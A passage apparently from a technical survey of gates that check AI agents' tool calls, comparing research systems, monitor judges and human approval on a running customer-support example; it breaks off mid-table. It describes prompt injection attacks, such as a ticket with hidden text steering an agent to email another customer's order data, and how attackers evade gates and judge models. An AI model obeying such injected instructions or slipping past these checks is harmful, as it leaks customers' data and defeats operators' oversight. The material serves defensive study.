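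With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks stopped by the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while the share stopped by ContrAgent stayed at 98%. The agent completed fewer permitted tasks, 68% instead of 90%, because a gate does not make a model more capable. SOPBench also made the rules easier to write than they would be for most companies, because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions that ContrAgent could compile directly. A support company usually starts from a document in plain language.

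Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded prompt injection attacks on 22 models, using contracts that blocked calls whose destination came from a tool's output, a form of taint tracking. The attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The lists of legitimate destinations came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real gate would not have. Contracts learned from the attacks lowered the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on the same attacks.

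LeanGuard checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids, and LeanGuard combines them as follows:

allow(*c*) = (at least one permit matches *c*) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no forbid matches *c*) and (no rule fails with an error)

This extends the formula in AWS's Cedar with requirements and an explicit condition for errors. For the support agent, one permit could cover all six tools, and the verification rule would be a requirement on `issue_refund`. Because of the error condition, the gate blocks the call if, for example, an order record has no amount. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call exactly when the policy's formal definition does. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the check doesn't delay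 the agent's calls.

They tested LeanGuard on 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Without a gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that changed stored data in violation of the policy. These calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, and 17 of the calls broke an order rule, for example by acting before identifying the customer. The true total may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran. As with Agent-C, this follows from the design, and the result confirms that every call in the experiment went through the gate.

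The second LeanGuard experiment used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. DTap includes both indirect injections and direct ones, in which the malicious request is in the user's message.

| Tasks | Measure | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven domains | Direct injection succeeds | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| All seven domains | Indirect injection succeeds | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| All seven domains | Harmless task succeeds | 53.1% | 12.5% |
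| Telecom only | Direct injection succeeds | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Telecom only | Indirect injection succeeds | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| Telecom only | Harmless task succeeds | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The fall from 57.9% to 5.9% is weak evidence about order rules. The policy in this experiment let agents read data but not change anything, which stopped most attacks along with most useful work. The telecom results are better evidence of how much useful work LeanGuard blocks, because harmless tasks there rarely need to change data. But they don't show how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that, like the support agent, has to pay refunds. In the attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the gate allowed no calls that changed data. The harm was in the agent's written answer, such as a wrong bill amount, which a tool-call gate does not check.

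### Helping the agent find a permitted order

An agent that breaks an order rule can often recover by making the missing call and trying again, but it first has to find out which call is missing. In the τ²-bench experiment, Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with feedback that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

| Result over all five models | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
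|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that later succeeded properly | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Bare denials reduced this rate by a statistically significant amount, while the smaller reduction with feedback could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of denial could also be due to chance, although four of the five models did better with feedback. The largest model completed 75.9% of tasks with bare denials but 71.2% with feedback. Feedback probably didn't cause this drop, because 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials involved no denials in the run with feedback.

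Even with feedback, the agents recovered from only 9% of denied actions. Many of these denials had no remedy, because the policy ruled out the action or the agent had already carried it out. LeanGuard can also search for a corrected version of a call and prove that the policy allows it. In a test on recorded denials, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls whose arguments were at fault. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown.

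MENTOR also tells the agent which call to make next. Before any session, language models turn a written manual into two sets of rules, one on the order of calls and the other on their arguments. MENTOR uses the order rules to map every situation that can arise and, for each one, which calls are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to finishing. In a travel example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the distance check for the same route.

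A gate needs definite facts to apply such rules, but tasks and tool outputs are often free text. MENTOR therefore uses another language model as a labeller. It turns the task into structured data, such as the route and whether the traveller has an urgent reason, and gives each text output a label from a fixed list, such as "500 km or more". The gate then uses fixed rules to make its decision.

Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. Across four domains, MENTOR raised this share by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the benefit was greater consistency. On the airline tasks, for example, Haiku's success rate in single attempts stayed at 67%, while the share it completed correctly in all five rose from 55% to 64%.

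MENTOR's advice appears to matter a great deal. In one test, the researchers had their language models write rules for AgentSpec, which blocks calls without suggesting alternatives. Qwen3 succeeded on all five attempts at 28% of a set of office tasks without a gate, 19% with AgentSpec and 58% with MENTOR. The two systems also express rules differently, so the advice may not account for the whole gap.

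MENTOR suits procedures that an agent carries out alone. According to its paper, it does not apply where the agent has to converse with people. The support agent could use it for routine tickets but not for long exchanges with a customer. The experiments also measured compliance rather than resistance to attack. Since the labeller reads untrusted text, hidden instructions in a ticket might mislead it as well as the agent.

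### What happens when a rule is wrong

Order rules are especially easy to get wrong. Anand and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even experts had difficulty with temporal logic.

An operator may also leave out a rule. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which 23 models had done something forbidden, and their contracts detected only 75% of them. The checks on individual facts were almost always correct, so most of the misses came from rules missing from the contracts.

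Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft LeanGuard's τ²-bench policies and then corrected them by hand. The proofs establish that the program follows these policies, but they can't show that the policies match the company's intentions. In the runs with feedback enabled, a judge model still found apparent violations in 88 where LeanGuard had allowed every call. Some of these were errors by the judge. Others involved requirements that the policy left out, such as a limit on the total amount of data an agent may add to a customer's plan. In a few cases the rule was correct but relied on a simulated confirmation screen, which had recorded an approval that the customer had not given in that form.

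A rule that is too strict can block a chain of later calls. In the medical part of DTap, LeanGuard refused to register patients, so the agents could do nothing that depended on a registration. This refusal was the first intervention in 992 of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard and failed with it. An error in the verification step would similarly prevent the support agent from refunding any customer.

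Language models produced all of MENTOR's rules. One model translated the manual into rules, another wrote sample sessions to test the translation, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two is some evidence that the rules are right, but both could misread the same sentence. The quality of the model that wrote the rules made a large difference on the office tasks. With rules from Claude Opus 5, Qwen3 completed 64% of the tasks in all three attempts. With rules from a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8, it completed 34%. On retail tasks, the differences were smaller and followed no clear pattern.

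A poor labeller did even more damage. In one domain, Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but no more than 7% when any of five open models did it without special training. With no gate, it had completed 33% on a stricter test that required five successes per task. When the labeller was a small open model that the researchers had trained on GPT-4.1's labels, Qwen3 completed 68%.

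A rule can also be correct but unsuitable for automatic enforcement. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check recorded τ²-bench runs against the written policies. These policies all forbid an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that ended with the right result, so enforcing it live would have interrupted nearly every successful run.

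## Gating on what the session has already read and done

Whoever writes an order rule has to know in advance which calls are dangerous together. Some attacks use only routine calls in a routine order and do harm through the information that passes from one call to the next.

Suppose a thief opens an account with the support company and sends a ticket about a late parcel. Hidden text in the ticket contains another customer's order number and an instruction to look up that order and include the details in the reply. The agent reads the ticket, searches for the order number and emails the result to the thief. The company's rules allow all three calls because the ticket is the one assigned to the session, the search contains one complete order number, and the recipient is the customer who opened the ticket.

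To stop such an email, a gate can track what the session has read. It marks data as tainted if the data came from an untrusted source, or marks a whole session as tainted if the session touched one. Gates can mark private data in the same way.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent lacks any one of them, hidden instructions can't make it fetch private data and send it out.

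A single product can supply all three. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues that anyone can write, open private code repositories, and create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that outsiders may be able to read. Operators can easily overlook an outgoing channel, because any tool that makes a web request can send data out in that request, even if the tool is meant only to load an image. Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers found the flaw. The vendors usually fixed it by closing the outgoing channel, but they can't do that for users who combine tools from several makers.

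Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of three properties within a session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

| Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | Where the support agent has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | A: processes untrustworthy inputs | `read_ticket` |
| Access to private data | B: has access to sensitive systems or private data | `search_customers`, `read_file`, `issue_refund` |
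| Ability to communicate externally | C: changes state or communicates externally | `send_email`, `issue_refund` |

Meta's Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. For example, it covers a ticket that tricks the agent into paying a refund, because the payment system is sensitive and a refund changes its state. The trifecta doesn't cover this attack because it steals no data.

Meta shows three ways to make an email assistant follow the rule. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The support company can't use the first two, because its tickets come from strangers and its agent needs customer records. It has to restrict what the agent sends and pays, and its existing rule on recipients would not stop the thief.

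A design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also warns that the rule does not address an agent's ordinary mistakes, and presents it as a supplement to giving each agent as few permissions as possible.

### One mark for the whole session

The trifecta and the Rule of Two describe what an agent is able to do. A gate can apply the same reasoning to what a session has actually done, so that every tool stays available until the dangerous combination arises. With session-level taint, the gate needs only two marks, one for having read untrusted text and one for having read private data. In the notation of the order rules, with ∧ for "and", the rule is:

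G (external → ¬(O untrusted ∧ O private))

The gate blocks the agent from sending anything outside the company once the session has read both untrusted text and private data. The order doesn't matter, because instructions hidden in the untrusted text can tell the agent to fetch a private record or to send one already in its context.

This rule is easy to enforce because the gate treats all text the session has read as having influenced the model, so it doesn't need to trace which text did. The rule therefore still holds if the model translates, summarizes or encodes the data.

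However, the gate soon marks almost every session. The support agent reads a ticket in its first call and usually a customer record soon after, so the gate would block nearly every reply. If it required human approval instead, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would have to review about 1,000 requests. People approve nearly all such requests, so they would probably approve the thief's email too.

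More specific marks can help. Instead of one mark for private data, the gate can keep a set *R* of the customers whose records the session has read. It then allows an email to customer *c* only if *R* contains nobody else:

*R* ⊆ {*c*}

An ordinary session reads one customer's record and writes to that customer, so the email passes. The thief's session has also read a stranger's record, so the gate holds the reply. If mistyped order numbers cause the agent to open the wrong customer's record in 1 session in 500, as in the canary example, a person would review about two sessions a day instead of 1,000. The gate still doesn't need to track data through the model. But the rule protects only the secrecy of records, and it wouldn't stop someone from writing a ticket that talks the agent into a refund.

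An operator can also arrange the work so that the combination never arises. Meta allows an agent's permissions to change during a session, but only in one direction. The agent might start with internet access but no internal data, then lose the ability to communicate when it opens the internal systems. Restoring communication later would be unsafe because the untrusted text would still be in the context.

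The operator can also start a new session with an empty context, but this helps only if they limit what passes into it. A free-text summary of the ticket from the old session may still contain the hidden instructions, so the gate should mark the new session too if it receives one.

### Permitted calls that add up

Harm can also accumulate through amounts. The company's gate lets the agent refund up to 100 euros without asking anyone. If a customer has five orders and complains about all of them, the agent could pay five refunds of 90 euros, or 450 euros in total, without any review. A limit of one refund per order would not prevent this. The gate has to calculate the total that would exist if the proposed call succeeded, for example:

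refunds already paid to *c* today + proposed amount ≤ 200 euros

Like the limit on refunds per order, this total has to cover all of a customer's sessions. The gate should also add each amount to the total when it allows the call, so that two simultaneous refunds can't both pass.

Some accumulated effects are harder to count. An agent might copy a confidential file into an archive, create a public link to the archive and email the link to a customer. Each operation is routine, but together they publish the file. The email looks harmless on its own, so the gate can catch this only if it has recorded that the archive contains the file.

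*Sapien* (2026) offers a policy language for rules that depend on what an agent has done and learned. In its developers' evaluation, the engine that enforces these rules kept the agent useful and tightly limited what it could do even when fully hijacked.

### Following each value to its source

Value-level taint marks individual pieces of data instead of the session. A gate can then refuse an email address that came from a ticket and accept one from the customer database, even if the agent read both in the same session.

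Tracking values is difficult because they pass through the model. An ordinary program can copy the mark along with a value, but a language model reads its whole context and writes new text, and nothing in that text shows which passages determined it. Comparing strings doesn't solve the problem, because a tool's name may match the company's own list exactly even when hidden text led the model to choose that tool.

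*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes CXI, a system that restricts what can influence a tool call's protected arguments, which are those that determine the call's effect, such as a recipient or a file path. Untrusted text can influence a protected argument only through a "typed release", in which trusted code checks one narrow value, such as an order number, and approves it for one argument. CXI lets other untrusted text through only as "opaque data", which a tool may display or store but not act on.

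Under CXI, a refund by the support agent could work as follows.

1. A model reads the ticket and proposes order number 5512.
2. Trusted code confirms that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, then releases the number for the order argument of `issue_refund`.
3. The amount comes from the order database, and the recipient of the confirmation email from the customer database.
4. The email may quote the customer's complaint as opaque data.

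The agent can't pass an address from the ticket's hidden text as the recipient argument, because no release exists for it. If the company applies the same check to `search_customers`, the thief's search also fails, because the order belongs to somebody else.

CXI keeps untrusted text away from protected arguments in one of two ways. If the operator runs an open model, the software can hide untrusted passages from the model while it generates those arguments. Commercial providers don't offer this control, so with their models CXI extracts facts from the untrusted text in one step and fills in the arguments in a separate step that never receives that text. The operator can verify what it sent to the provider but not what happened inside the provider's system.

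A call's content can legitimately depend on untrusted text, as when a coding agent writes a fix for a bug that a stranger reported. In such cases, CXI runs only the exact change that a validator has approved. CXI also requires a separate, single-use permission for each call, because hidden text could otherwise trigger a second refund whose arguments are all correct.

Tests of CXI on 720 runs of AgentDojo tasks and 400 runs of a coding agent found no unauthorized argument, effect or call that got through. As with Agent-C and LeanGuard, this result largely follows from the design.

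The coding results give a better idea of how much useful work the gate prevents. The agent completed 231 of the 400 tasks safely. In 73 runs, the software could not parse the model's output. In 61, the proposed change was not authorized, and in 35 an authorized change ran but did not solve the task. The gate's refusals may therefore account for up to 61 lost tasks, though some of those changes may have deserved refusal. Its strict format may also have caused some of the parsing failures. On AgentDojo, 199 of 720 runs ended in safe completion, but the runs covered six defence setups, so that ratio is not a success rate for CXI.

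Tracking the origin of arguments is not enough to stop every attack. In a smaller comparison, an approximation of argument tracking rejected 12 of 20 constructed attacks, while CXI rejected all 20. The approximation missed attacks that caused an unauthorized call or retry, and attacks that substituted false evidence about how an argument was produced. Both methods allowed all six harmless cases.

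CXI requires a lot of policy work. To cover 24 tools and other endpoints, the researchers classified 149 arguments and wrote 141 tests. Their first audit produced 18 findings, including text fields that were too permissive and values approved for too many destinations. An operator with only six tools would have much less to classify but could make the same mistakes. The support company would still need its rule on whose records a session has read, because CXI controls what untrusted text can influence but not where private data may go.

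### Marks that travel between agents

When several agents share a task, one may retrieve a confidential file, another rewrite it and a third email the result. A gate that checks only the third agent's session would find no record that the file had been opened.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) passes taint labels along with every message between agents. Its standard set has seven labels: two for sensitive data and credentials, four for risky actions such as external messages and destructive changes, and one for attempts to override the agents' planning. SafeFlow holds irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path that led to them. It releases an action only if the task needs it and the target is authorized.

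On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 90.6%. When agents could pass only three of the seven labels to each other, the attack success rate rose to 22.8%, so part of the protection depends on agents passing on all the labels.

SafeFlow is less certain than CXI because a language model assigns the initial labels and reconstructs the context of each step. If the model misses a sensitive source, the later rules have no label to act on. Attacks designed to hide labels, split the work further or disguise the tools succeeded 22.7% of the time on average. Text aimed at the defence's own model had a smaller effect; for example, a false claim of authorization raised attack success from 12.7% to 15.4%. On harmful tasks, SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds.

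*Token-Flow Firewall* applies similar checks to long-running agents that retain data. It inspects most actions locally and sends only ambiguous, high-risk ones to a stronger judge. On its benchmark, attack success fell to 12.5%, and 97.4% of harmless actions passed. The delay in harmless cases was 0.69 seconds.

### Gates built from records of normal work

An operator can record what the agent does in ordinary sessions and block anything that departs from it, instead of writing rules about data. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a "behavioral firewall" called Praetor, which compiles verified harmless runs into an automaton. Security researchers had earlier used the same approach to recognize compromised programs by their unusual sequences of system calls.

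Each state in Praetor's automaton consists of the latest tool called and up to three calls before it. Praetor records which tools followed each state and discards states with fewer than three recorded continuations. For every remaining transition, it also sets bounds on the arguments:

- **Numbers** must fall within the recorded range, widened by 5% at each end. If past refunds ran from 5 to 80 euros, Praetor would accept 4.75 to 84 euros.
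- **Fixed choices** must match a recorded value.
- **Free text** must be similar enough in meaning to earlier values, as measured by a small language model that converts text into numbers.
- **Sensitive text**, such as a file path, must match a recorded value exactly.

In Dang's example, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. Hidden text contains an instruction to email an outside address right after reading the ticket. No recorded run goes straight from reading a ticket to sending an email, so Praetor blocks the email. If the instruction had been to write a summary first, the order would have been normal, and only the arguments of the tool calls could have revealed the attack.

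Dang compared Praetor with AEGIS, which checks the content of each call against known attack patterns. The table covers three structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration.

| Gate | All attacks that succeeded | Multi-step data thefts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| AEGIS | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Praetor | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Praetor and AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.0% |

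AEGIS had stopped every attack in its developers' own suite, so its 12.8% here also shows how much such results depend on the choice of attacks. Praetor's largest advantage was against multi-step theft, where each call can look acceptable alone. But in the customer-service workflow, 42% of the blocked thefts required a tool that never appeared in the records, so a plain allow list would also have stopped them without tracking the sequence.

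Praetor added a median of 2.2 milliseconds per call, and 2.0% of benign tasks failed with it. Dang set aside 100 harmless runs to measure false positives, so the 2.0% probably represents two failed tasks. If so, the true rate could be as high as 7%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

The number of earlier calls Praetor keeps affects both security and how often benign tasks fail. Among a set of attacks designed to exploit sequences, 100% succeeded when it kept one earlier call, 45% when it kept two, and none when it kept three. Keeping four raised the benign task failure rate to 3.2%, and keeping five raised it to 7.1%, because each longer sequence appeared less often in the records. Even at the best setting, Praetor drops a call after a few steps, so an operator who wants to block external email at any point after a confidential read would still need a mark that lasts for the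 whole session.

### How much depends on the argument bounds

An attacker can learn which sequences the automaton allows. In one of Dang's tests, attackers could probe the gate 100 times and see whether it allowed each call. They discovered 88% of the permitted transitions, including those to the most valuable tools, but only 1.2% of their attacks succeeded, because the malicious arguments still fell outside the bounds.

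A second test spliced data-theft instructions onto normal sequences in 1,000 ways. Only 14 produced a sequence that the automaton allowed, and the argument bounds stopped all 14. With so few cases, the attacks' true success rate against the argument bounds could be as high as 23%.

The bounds on free text need maintenance. Without it, attackers who replaced words with synonyms evaded the gate 18% of the time. Dang therefore recommends exact lists for sensitive arguments, but these work only if the same values recur. The support agent writes to a different customer in almost every session, so a list of past recipients would block most legitimate emails. Similarity to past addresses would be a poor test too, because an attacker's address can look like any other. The company should keep its existing rule on recipients.

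### Fixed workflows and open-ended work

Praetor works best for an agent with a narrow job. Dang's customer-service agent had 15 tools, but on average only 1.8 of them could follow any given state. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with more varied work, at 8.6% for a travel planner with 32 tools and 12.6% for a research agent with 64. The average across all five scenarios was 5.6%.

An agent doing open-ended work keeps producing legitimate sequences of tool calls that the records don't contain. The operator can accept more transitions, which gives attackers more permitted sequences to use, or keep the automaton strict and block useful work. More records may help, but they can't cover tasks the agent has never been given.

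*Automata from Agent Traces* provides some independent evidence that agents' behaviour is regular enough to record. Automata built from twelve public datasets needed only 7 to 43 states and reproduced almost all the behaviour in runs set aside for testing. They were built to predict an agent's next step and detect failing runs, not to stop attacks. The result doesn't show that such small automata would reject malicious runs, because an automaton that accepts almost any sequence would also reproduce normal runs well.

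Records also become outdated. If the support company adds a tool or changes its refund procedure, Praetor will block the new sequences until a person approves them and the automaton is rebuilt. If the recorded runs already contain an attack, the gate will treat it as normal. Dang assumes that the runs are clean and suggests collecting them in an isolated test environment. Recording live tickets would be riskier, since the company might not notice a successful injection.

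### Lists of known attack sequences

A gate can instead allow every sequence except those that resemble a known attack. Pipelock, an open-source proxy for agent traffic, includes ten attack patterns, which cover scouting a system, stealing credentials, gathering data for removal, keeping access for later and sending data out. The case for this approach is strongest when an agent's work is unpredictable. Pipelock's developer, LPW, argues in *What is an agent firewall?* that nobody can write a static allow list for an agent that improvises.

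CloneGuard, a similar tool for coding agents, lets an agent open a `.env` file, which often contains passwords, because developers have good reasons to read such files. If the agent then tries to send the data out with a network command, CloneGuard blocks the command.

Rules this specific can have very few false alarms. In prodnull's *Evaluation Results*, part of CloneGuard's documentation, one sequence rule raised five false alarms across 208,127 real coding-agent sessions, and another raised none. The second rule's true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 70,000 sessions at 95% confidence, but that is low enough for most teams to block such calls automatically. These counts don't measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

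Like deny rules under default-allow, lists of attack sequences miss anything their authors did not foresee. For example, in the case of the thief's ticket at the support company, the agent reads a ticket, searches for one order and sends a reply. This is its normal work, so a pattern that matched the sequence would block nearly every session.

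## Calls that are refused or left undecided

Fixed rules can't settle every call. If the support agent has opened a stranger's record and then drafts a reply to its customer, the gate holds the email and can pass the decision to a judge model or a person. If the answer is no, the operator also has to choose what to tell the agent about the refusal.

### Policies in plain language

Google began previewing its semantic governance policies on 20 November 2026, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026). The operator writes rules in ordinary English, and a judge model applies them to every tool call. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process.

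1. The agent's model replies with a proposed tool call, and Google's gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent program.
2. The gateway sends the judge the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the policies for that agent.
3. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the policies. Both checks must pass.
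4. If either check fails, the agent program receives a denial message in place of the call.

Google illustrates the system with a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, open files, send email and delete drafts. A single policy allows the agent to send the quarterly results only to company addresses until the company announces its earnings. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reports three outcomes.

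| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The user asked for it, and the policy permits the recipient |
| Email the results to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | The policy forbids it, even though the user asked |
| Delete the drafts in a forecasts folder, as hidden text in a document instructs | Deny | The user did not ask for it, and no policy allows deletions |

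In the second case, the judge blocks the whole email rather than just removing the forbidden addresses. A fixed rule could check those addresses, but the judge is useful here mainly because it can recognize unreleased results in free text, which a fixed rule would struggle to do.

In Google's documentation, the judge also enforces a $75 refund limit. A fixed rule would do this better, because it compares the numbers exactly and gives the same answer every time. For the support company, a judge is more useful for a condition that stored data can't settle, such as "refund if the customer was treated unfairly".

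Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, acknowledges that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and she recommends a dry run before enforcement. In a dry run, the judge evaluates every call and logs its verdict and reasons but blocks nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. The support company could compare these verdicts with its staff's decisions and reword any policy that the judge misreads. It should also submit some calls several times to measure how much the verdicts vary.

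The judge works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. Sehrawat therefore advises operators to put any fact that a policy depends on, such as the earnings date, into the agent's instructions. This is practical for a date but not for the refund history of every order, which the gate still has to look up.

The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece. An operator has to turn off streaming in the agent, or tool calls may go through without a verdict. The gateway can also miss tool calls if its settings don't match the model provider's web address. Comparing the tool servers' logs with the judge's log would reveal both problems.

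How well the check on the user's intent works depends on who the user is. If an employee tells the support agent to answer a certain ticket, an email of customer records to an outside address clearly doesn't fit the request. If customers chat with the agent directly, the thief is the user, and only the company's policies can rule out the email. A vague request also weakens the check. In another of Google's examples, a user tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can", which gives the judge little to compare a call with.

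Faisal reports that Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo. Anthropic has already published error rates for a similar judge.

### What a judge should read

Claude Code's auto mode uses fixed rules to approve read-only tools and file edits inside the project directory. A judge model decides most other calls, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs.

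Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the judge's input so that the agent could not persuade the judge to approve a bad call. It also removed tool output, which can contain hidden instructions. The judge rarely needs either. If an agent tries to send passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned, the call is suspicious whatever text prompted it. But without tool output, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. Anthropic also tried a judge that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

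The two-stage judge's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The judge also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Auto mode now has a category of hard denials for actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the judge should never approve, even if the user asks.

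Giving the judge more facts about the agent's surroundings can also help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. When Anthropic then gave the judge details such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved judge caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

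Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the judge's effect, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about judges in general. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

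*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a guard that reads the conversation with one that doesn't. The agent works for a simulated shop and has 33 tools. A simulated customer tries to persuade the agent to break the shop's policy, and changes tactics when it resists. The customer might claim a manager's authority or say that another employee has already approved the request.

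Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the call's arguments, the current database and earlier tool results. Policy-Guard is a judge model that also receives the written policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for each tool. Both check only calls that would change stored data, and when they block one, they return an explanation and a permitted next step.

The benchmark counts a failure if the agent calls a forbidden tool or if the final database differs from the safe outcome. An agent that resists the attack but then fails to carry out a permitted alternative therefore also fails. A second measure, Paired Selective Trustworthiness (PST), combines resistance with usefulness:

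PST = average over attacks of (*r* × *c*)

Here *r* is 1 if the agent handled the attack safely and explicitly refused the forbidden request, and 0 otherwise. The variable *c* is the share of closely related legitimate tasks that the agent completed, so an agent that refuses every request scores zero.

| Average over six models | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that caused a failure | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
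| PST | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

Policy-Guard prevented slightly more failures, but Tool-Guard did much better on the combined measure, PST. With Policy-Guard, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused more attacks than they did without a guard, yet their PST fell, so they must have completed fewer of the related legitimate tasks. Dividing PST by the refusal rate gives a rough success rate on those tasks of 93% without a guard, 95% with Tool-Guard and 84% with Policy-Guard.

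Tool-Guard can miss a violation that is evident only from the dialogue. Suppose a man tells the support agent that he is using his sister's account and wants her order refunded, and company policy forbids this. A check of stored data would allow the refund because the order, the account and the amount all match, but a judge that reads his message could stop it.

Policy-Guard can also block a legitimate request that sounds like an attack. In one pair of TACT-Bench tasks, the attacker asks for a refund to a new gift card sent to an outside address, and the honest customer asks for a refund to a gift card already in the account. The conversations may sound alike, but a database lookup distinguishes the two requests. If the judge hits an error, Policy-Guard fails open and lets the call run.

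With either guard, about 30% of attacks still caused a failure. A harder version of the benchmark, in which the customer first makes an unrelated legitimate request, raised the average failure rate without a guard to 56.3%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the increase to the trust that the first request builds. They did not test the guards on these conversations, but a judge that reads the first request might be affected too.

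### Asking a person

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In a more direct test, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

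The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers might have been more careful with their own code, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the drop within sessions suggests that each extra prompt makes the others less effective.

Asking a person about every call the judge allows would also have added little. The testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so the testers and auto mode together would have caught 943 of 1,053, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

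Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn the gate off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

The support company should therefore send a person only the few calls where an answer is likely to matter. If 2% of its 1,000 daily sessions involve a refund above 100 euros, that person gets 20 prompts a day, plus about two more from the rule on strangers' records. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google's tools for Gmail and Drive prompt the user whenever an agent tries to send an email, change sharing permissions or make bulk edits. This may suit an employee whose assistant sends a few messages a day, but not a company whose agent sends one in nearly every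 session.

People do reject other kinds of request. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read plans and disagree with them. The support company could therefore ask for approval once, for the complete outcome of a ticket, with the refund and the reply on the same screen.

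A prompt to a reviewer needs to contain the facts the decision depends on, and the gate should take them from the company's systems. For a refund of 140 euros, these are the customer's name, what the customer paid, what the company has already refunded, and the limit that triggered the question. For the held email, the reviewer needs the recipient, the full text and a warning that the session opened somebody else's record. The agent's explanation should not replace these facts, because a misdirected agent may give a convincing one. If nobody answers in time, the gate should deny the call.

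### The denial message

After a denial, the agent program has to return something to the model, or the model can't continue. The operator can choose among four kinds of response.

| Response | Example for the support agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "This call is not permitted." | The agent may repeat the call or give up on a task it could have finished |
| Reason with a hint | "Verify the customer, then request the refund again." | The reason may reveal something confidential |
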